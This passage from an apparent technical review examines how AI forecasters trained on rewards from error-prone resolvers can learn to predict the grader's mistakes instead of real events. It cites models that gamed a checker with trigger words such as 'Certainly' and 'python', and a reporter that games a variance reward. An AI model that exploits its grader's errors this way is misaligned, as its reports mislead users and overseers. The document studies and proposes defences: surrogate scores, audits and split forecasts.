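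Wrong reference answers belong in the last group, because each one stays with its question whatever the model writes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, replacing some or all of the reference answers with mistakes the model had made before training. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang also found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct in earlier work that had suggested entirely wrong answers did less harm.

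People had also made mistakes in 372 of a sample of 600 exercises on writing database queries. Models trained on the original sample were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on a corrected version.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less harm from weak tests in programming. A wrong program sometimes passes the original tests, which number about three per task, and it passes every time it is submitted. Zhang trained one group of models on these tests and another on stricter ones, with about 105 tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But when Zhang used the strict tests to check both groups on new tasks, they differed by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs also didn't grow during training.

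Each mistake in Zhang's weak tests involves a particular wrong program for one task, so learning to repeat it does little to help a model on other tasks. But a resolver that overlooks a government register makes the same mistake on every new question about the register. Zhang's result is therefore reassuring about one-off mistakes in rulings, but less so about mistakes that affect a whole topic.

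### Errors a forecaster can predict but not trigger

A forecaster that only reports probabilities on past questions can't trigger its grader's errors, but it can benefit from them much more easily than a mathematics model can. A mathematics model gains from a wrong reference answer only if it produces that same wrong number. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a forecaster that recognises a reversed ruling only needs to move its probability toward the other answer. In the worked case, this improves its expected Brier score on that question from 0.73 to 0.09.

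Training therefore pushes the forecaster towards the resolver's predictable errors, much as it pushed the arithmetic models towards "Certainly" and "python". But the checker made more mistakes as those models learned to write the trigger words. In the "python" experiment, it wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, and the models still collapsed. By contrast, if a resolver got 5% of past rulings wrong, the error rate is still 5% at the end of training, and the forecaster stops adapting once it reports the probability of each ruling. Its ability to predict events could collapse only if the resolver had already been wrong, in a recognisable way, on a large share of the questions.

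Random errors are also somewhat worse for a forecaster than for a mathematics model. A checker that is wrong 5% of the time accepts a correct answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, so giving the correct answer is still the best strategy. *Checking the Checkers* describes a theory in which the speed of learning depends on one minus the sum of the two error rates, the same factor that multiplies p in the formula for the ruling probability. As long as this factor is positive, the theory predicts that training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. For a forecaster, random errors change which probability scores best, for example from 90% to 86% at the same 5% error rate, and longer training doesn't correct this.

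The forecaster would move into the more dangerous group if its output could affect its grade. This could happen if a language model grades the forecaster's reasoning, or if the forecaster trains on unresolved questions that it can influence.

Most of the evidence on faulty graders comes from a narrow range of experiments. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The limit on a forecaster's damage follows from the Brier score, so it doesn't depend on these experiments. They are more relevant to how far a real forecaster moves from p towards r, where forecasting may differ from mathematics. Unlike a correct answer to a sum, a good forecast of 90% looks bad one time in ten even when every ruling is accurate. This randomness makes a resolver's habits harder to detect, especially when they affect only a few questions.

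The effect of model size is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, but they compared only those two sizes. A more capable forecaster could still move closer to r than a weaker one trained on the same questions, since it has less to learn about events.

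## Ways to keep the forecast aimed at the event

A developer who knows how often a resolver makes mistakes can still use its rulings and adjust the scoring to account for the errors. Liu and Chen worked out a correction that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probability of the event, even though each score still depends on a ruling that may be wrong.

### A score that allows for wrong rulings

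The correction is called a surrogate scoring rule. Let S(q, 1) be the ordinary score of a forecast q when the answer is yes, and S(q, 0) its score when the answer is no. S can be any strictly proper rule. After a yes ruling, the surrogate score is

[(1 − e0)S(q, 1) − e1S(q, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

and after a no ruling it is

[(1 − e1)S(q, 0) − e0S(q, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

If the event happened, the resolver rules yes with probability 1 − e1 and no with probability e1. In the average over these two rulings, the S(q, 0) terms cancel, and the coefficient of S(q, 1) is [(1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1e0] / (1 − e0 − e1), which equals 1. The average is therefore S(q, 1), the score a perfect resolver would have given. The same steps give S(q, 0) when the event didn't happen.

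On the ferry question, the ministry has a 60% chance of posting its notice in time. The administrator has a false-yes rate of 25% and never misses a yes, so the question has a 70% chance of resolving yes. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast | Surrogate score after a yes | Surrogate score after a no | Expected ordinary score | Expected surrogate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
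| 60% | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The ordinary score favours a forecast of 70% and the surrogate score favours 60%. This administrator's noes are always right, but some of the yeses should have been noes. The surrogate score makes up for the missing noes by penalising the forecaster more heavily whenever the administrator records a no.

The correction makes scores noisier. The gap between a forecast's score after a yes and its score after a no grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e0 − e1), so the variance is

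r(1 − r)[S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]² / (1 − e0 − e1)²

The table shows the effect for a 90% forecast of an event with a 90% chance, when both error rates are the same.

| Each error rate | Standard deviation of the surrogate Brier score | Questions needed to match 100 with perfect rulings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 165 |
| 25% | 0.73 | 930 |
| 40% | 1.97 | 6,800 |
| 45% | 3.99 | 27,600 |

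A developer with an automated question pipeline can easily afford the extra questions at 5%, but not at 45%.

The developer also has to know the error rates. If the assumed rates are wrong, the surrogate score rewards whatever probability the earlier formula for recovering p gives with those rates. For example, if the developer assumes 5% errors in both directions but only 3% of some group of questions resolve yes, the formula gives an impossible event probability of −2.2%. The highest-scoring forecast under the Brier score is then 0%, while under the log score the expected reward grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0%, unless the allowed probabilities have a floor.

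### Error rates and scores without true answers

Liu and Chen show that a developer can estimate constant error rates without knowing any true answers if three resolvers with similar rates rule independently on the same questions. The developer counts how often one resolver rules yes, how often a pair both rule yes, and how often all three do. Suppose 30% of events happen, and each resolver wrongly rules yes on 10% of the events that don't happen and wrongly rules no on 20% of those that do. The three frequencies are then 31%, 19.9% and 15.4%. From such frequencies, the developer can calculate both error rates and the share of events that happened, as long as they know whether that share is above one half. Comparing four or more rulings adds no information.

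The method fails when resolvers share their errors, as AI resolvers often do. If three resolvers always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the calculation gives an error rate of zero.

Forecasts by other people can also stand in for rulings. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that asked people to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. It was part of a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that covered about 3,000 publications and planned about 100 repeat studies with new data and 150 with existing data. The results would take a year, so the organisers used the participants' own forecasts to estimate surrogate answers and their error rates, and awarded monthly prizes for the best surrogate scores.

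Participation rose after the prizes began. Survey forecasts weighted by surrogate score correlated strongly with prices in the project's prediction markets. However, the organisers acknowledged that without the true answers they couldn't tell whether they had found the best forecasters. This correlation is weak evidence, because a crowd can make the same mistakes in a survey and in a market.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested the idea on 14 sets of human forecasts with known answers. They ranked forecasters using only one another's predictions, then averaged the forecasts of roughly the top tenth. With each of the five ranking methods they tried, this average was consistently more accurate than forecasts produced by four standard ways of combining everyone's predictions.

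A simpler method is a proxy scoring rule, which replaces the yes or no in the Brier score with a probability from another source. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) prove that honest forecasting remains the best strategy exactly when this proxy is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average. Their proxy was the crowd's average forecast pushed away from 50%, so that an average of 70% became 84%. On 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, scores against this proxy predicted who would forecast well on other questions almost as accurately as scores against the outcomes did.

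They acknowledge that such a proxy will be slightly biased, but think a forecaster would probably not know the bias well enough to exploit it. That is reasonable for a volunteer who answers a few dozen questions, but a model trained on thousands of proxy scores would learn the bias whether or not anyone intended it.

These methods were designed for answers that arrive late or never. They help less with a biased resolver, because the crowd may be forecasting the resolver too. If everyone else has studied the ferry administrator and enters 70%, a forecaster scored against the crowd has no reason to enter 60%.

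### Where constant corrections fail

According to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), the most widely used assumption about faulty labels is that error rates depend only on the true answer. The paper notes that methods without this assumption need another, such as an upper limit on the error rate. The most damaging errors for a forecaster to learn break this assumption because they depend on the question.

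Suppose again that every event has a 90% chance and the resolver reverses the answer on a recognisable 5% of questions. A developer who measures the overall error rate correctly would set the surrogate rule's error rate to 5% in both directions. The best forecast then moves from 10% to 5.6% on the reversed questions and from 90% to 94.4% on the ordinary ones, so both move further from the event probability. The correction raises the average extra Brier loss against events from 0.032 to 0.038.

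Such corrections have also failed in experiments on mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang replaced half the reference answers with a model's own mistakes and tried five modified training methods, including one that corrects rewards for known error rates. Even with the true error rates, this method did not consistently outperform ordinary GRPO. All five methods left the model 3.1 to 7.3 points less accurate than a model trained on clean data. On database queries with human errors, models trained with the reward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on corrected answers.

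Corrections have worked elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, and a correction raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. The developers estimated the rate of wrong rejections during training by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second checker. According to the survey, researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error.

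A developer could use separate error rates for each topic. On the reversed questions both rates are 100%, so the surrogate rule correctly swaps yes and no. But someone first has to find those questions and measure the rates. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, includes a proof that three equally reliable, independent labels per item are enough to determine error rates that vary between items, but two are not. A developer with three AI resolvers has three rulings on each question, but the rulings are unlikely to be independent.

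### Which rulings to check by hand

In *Checking the Checkers*, the only remedy that worked for wrong reference answers was to check them again. For the database exercises, Zhu and Kang had one person propose a correction and another verify it independently, repeating this until they agreed. That was manageable for 600 exercises, but a training set for forecasters may contain tens of thousands of questions. Bosse and colleagues needed 13 minutes per question, and at that rate checking 10,000 rulings would take more than 2,000 hours.

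Developers can check fewer rulings if they choose carefully which ones to check. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models trained on their own majority answers. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. For forecasting questions, a developer could start by checking rulings on topics where resolvers disagree and rulings whose criteria require searching a register or reading a long PDF.

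Developers can also look for resolution errors among surprising rulings. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, suggest rechecking or discarding unusually influential examples when a few labelling mistakes could change what a model learns. A forecaster's developer should recheck surprising rulings rather than discard them, because unlikely events do sometimes happen. Suppose each event in a group has a 10% chance of happening, and the resolver errs 5% of the time whether or not the event happens. Then 14% of the questions resolve yes. Rechecking every yes removes the false ones and leaves 9.5%, close to the event probability. Discarding every yes would teach the forecaster that these events never happen.

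This won't expose a resolver that never finds notices in a government register. Each wrong "no" looks routine, particularly when the forecaster has already learned to predict it. Correcting a few of these rulings also has little effect. If notices appear half the time and a person checks a random tenth of the questions, only 5% of all the questions will resolve yes, so the forecaster will learn to predict 5% instead of 50%.

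The checked rulings therefore need extra weight. *Replication Markets* describes a payment rule that provides it. Each study has a known chance of being repeated, and if researchers repeat it, the market divides traders' payoffs by that chance. Markets on studies that aren't repeated pay nothing, but traders have the same incentive as if every study were going to be repeated. Liu, Gordon and colleagues give a flat 5% chance as a simple example, which would multiply payoffs by 20.

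A developer can combine this idea with routine rulings. Let a be the chance that a person audits the question. An unaudited question gets the usual score S(q, Z), while an audited one gets

S(q, Z) + [S(q, Y) − S(q, Z)] / a

Averaged over whether an audit happens, the score is S(q, Y), the score against the event, regardless of the resolver's error rates or how they vary. Suppose the forecaster gave a 10% chance that a notice would appear in the register, and one did appear but the resolver missed it. If the chance of an audit is one in ten, the forecaster's adjusted Brier score is 0.01 without an audit and 8.01 with one, for an average of 0.81. The audit probability can be higher for registers than for football scores, but it must be above zero for every group of questions whose errors the developer wants to correct.

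Auditing a tenth of 5,000 questions would take about 108 hours at Bosse and colleagues' pace. But scores as large as 8.01 make training unstable, and capping them would bring back some of the bias. An auditor's mistakes would also carry ten times the weight of the resolver's, so auditors would need to be very careful.

Using several different resolvers reduces the number of errors left to audit. They should differ in how they get their evidence and in which company built them. Three language models reading the same news articles will all miss a notice that no newspaper covered, but a program that reads the register directly will find it. Statistical methods can give less weight to judges whose errors overlap, but the evidence for these methods is mixed. *Checking the Checkers* cites one study where such a method beat a majority vote on most tests, and another where combining judges closed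 at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges made independent errors. Neither study trained a model on the combined judgments.

### What annulment removes

If a question turns out to be unclear, the resolver can annul it, which keeps an arbitrary yes or no out of the training data. Annulling is right when a data source shuts down before publishing the required figure. It works less well when the unclear outcome is one that readers cared about.

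In the ferry strike example, there is a 50% chance of a full agreement, a 20% chance of a summer truce and a 30% chance of neither. If the administrator annuls the question whenever there is a truce, 50 of every 80 scored questions like this one will resolve yes. The forecaster's best report is therefore 62.5%, the chance of a full agreement given that there is no truce. An islander could easily mistake this for the overall chance of a full agreement, which is 50%. The score also gives the forecaster no reason to learn how likely a truce is.

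Annulling unclear questions removes the most questions on contested subjects. Football matches rarely produce an unclear result, but ceasefires, disputed elections and strikes on closed military sites often do. A forecaster trained only on the clear cases learns about wars that ended with a signed agreement or plainly didn't end, but some of its users, such as an aid agency planning a convoy, need to know about partial truces. Its test score won't show this gap if the test set excludes the same cases.

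A developer could instead add a third answer and score it too. The forecaster would enter 50% for an agreement, 20% for a truce and 30% for neither, and the developer would score all three probabilities with a version of the Brier or log score for several options. Some prediction markets, such as Augur, similarly let traders bet that a question will be declared invalid. Naming the truce is better, because a truce is an event in the world, while "invalid" is a ruling that resolvers sometimes get wrong. Bosse and colleagues' system, for example, annulled far too few questions, so a forecaster trained on its rulings would learn that annulments almost never happen.

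Another option is to post several versions of the question and resolve each one exactly as written. One could ask whether the ministry will post a notice before 1 July, another whether two national newspapers will report a signed agreement, and a third whether ferries will leave the main port on 1 July. Human forecasters would find it tedious to keep all three forecasts up to date, but an AI forecaster can do it with little effort. The islander could then use the third forecast, and other readers could tell from a large gap between the three that the answer depends on the criteria. This helps when a question measures the wrong thing, but not when the resolver misreads the sources for every version.

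### Separate forecasts of the event and the ruling

The forecaster could also report its view of the event separately from its view of the resolver. It would enter the probability of the event, the probability of a yes ruling if the event happens, and the probability of a yes ruling if it doesn't. A program would combine the three into an overall probability of a yes ruling and score that. Readers would look only at the first number, and the forecaster could put everything it had learned about the resolver into the other two.

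Only the combination receives a score. All four forecasters in this table give a 70% chance of a yes ruling on the ferry question, so they get the same score whatever the administrator decides.

| Probability of the event | Chance of a yes ruling if it happens | Chance of a yes ruling if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 25% |
| 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 0% | any | 70% |

The first row is correct, but nothing in training favors it. The second is probably easier to learn, since the forecaster only has to enter the probability of the ruling as the probability of the event and treat the resolver as perfect.

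Christiano and colleagues study a more general version of this problem. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera. The model may contain information about the swap, since it has to predict the thief's actions, but a person watching the video can't tell. They want to train a second component, the reporter, to use the information inside the model to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

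They train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two kinds of reporter do well on these. A direct translator puts the model's knowledge into terms people understand, so it answers no when the diamond is a fake. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so it answers yes. Both get the same training score if the people labeling the cases never make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the labelers make systematic mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

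A forecaster that enters the probability of the event corresponds to the direct translator, and one that enters the probability of the ruling corresponds to the human simulator. Resolvers make systematic mistakes, so training on their rulings favours the human simulator. Splitting the forecast removes this advantage, because the forecaster can account for the mistakes in its other two numbers, but training then favours neither.

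Forecasting is easier than the diamond problem in one respect. Christiano and colleagues worry about cases that nobody could label correctly, but most forecasting questions have answers that a patient person can find, for example in a register notice. On an audited question, the developer knows both Y and Z, so they can score the event probability against Y and the relevant ruling probability against Z. With enough audits of a topic, only the first row of the table scores best there. The forecaster still has to apply what it learned to unaudited topics, where it could go back to treating every resolver as perfect.

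Rewarding forecasters for giving the event a different probability from the ruling is risky, because a forecaster could add a difference that has nothing to do with the resolver. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a similar problem with a plan to reward reporters, models that answer questions about what another model knows, when their answers vary more. A human simulator, a reporter that gives the answers a person would believe, could earn the reward by using the other model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would accept.

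In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), researchers tell the model during training how good its evaluator is, then ask it at deployment to answer as if the evaluator were ideal. The paper draws on evidence that language models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. In forecasting, each training question would carry a label describing its evaluator, such as "quick AI search", "AI panel" or "expert audit".

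Suppose these three resolvers miss 40%, 20% and 10% of the notices in a register, and notices appear half the time. The forecaster learns to enter 30%, 40% and 45% respectively. If asked about a perfect resolver, it should continue the pattern and enter 50%. But it might treat "perfect" as another name for the expert and enter 45%, and no training question would penalise that. Even then, the method helps, because the error is five points instead of the 20 under the quick search. The method fails if all the resolvers miss the same notices, because the rulings are then the same whichever resolver is named.

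### A test with randomly audited questions

Developers can't tell from the usual test score whether a remedy has worked, because that score is based on the same kind of rulings as the training rewards. They could instead have people establish what actually happened for a random sample of test questions, then score the same forecasts against both the routine rulings and the audited answers.

A forecaster's Brier score against the ruling differs from its score against the event only on questions where the ruling was wrong. On each of those questions, the first score minus the second is 1 − 2w, where w is the probability the forecaster gave to the wrong answer. The difference is positive if the forecaster leaned towards what happened and negative if it leaned towards the resolver's mistake. In the worked case with reversed rulings, a forecaster that reports the probability of the event scores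 0.122 against the rulings and 0.090 against the audited answers. A forecaster that has learned the reversals scores 0.090 against the rulings and 0.122 against the audited answers.

If 5% of rulings are wrong, an audit of 100 questions would find about five mistakes, and the difference of −0.032 would be less than two standard errors from zero. With 500 questions, it would be about four standard errors from zero. A difference near zero doesn't show that the forecaster is predicting events, because one that has only half learned the reversals, and enters 50% on those questions, gets the same score whether it is scored against the rulings or against what happened. The test also barely detects a forecaster that allows for scattered errors by entering 86% instead of 90%, but that adjustment misleads readers very little.

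A negative difference may predate training, because a forecaster from the same model family as the resolver may already misread the criteria in the same way. The developer should therefore score the untrained model on the same audited questions. If training improved the score against the rulings but worsened the score against events, the forecaster has probably learned the resolver's mistakes. Breaking the results down by topic would show which mistakes it learned, though each topic needs enough audits to contain several.

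The audited questions have to be a random sample, or a weighted one with known selection probabilities. Auditing only disputed questions would miss the mistakes that nobody challenged. The auditors should not see the forecasts or the routine rulings, since either could influence them. They also need to know which event the developer means, because the ferry question can have one answer for an islander and another under the criteria. If the developer keeps choosing models by their audited scores, the forecasters will adapt to the auditors' habits too, so new people should do some of the audits.

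Auditors won't be able to settle some questions, such as whether a strike destroyed the facility at Fordow. The developer should publish the number and subjects of these questions, because readers can't use the test to judge how far to trust the forecaster on them.
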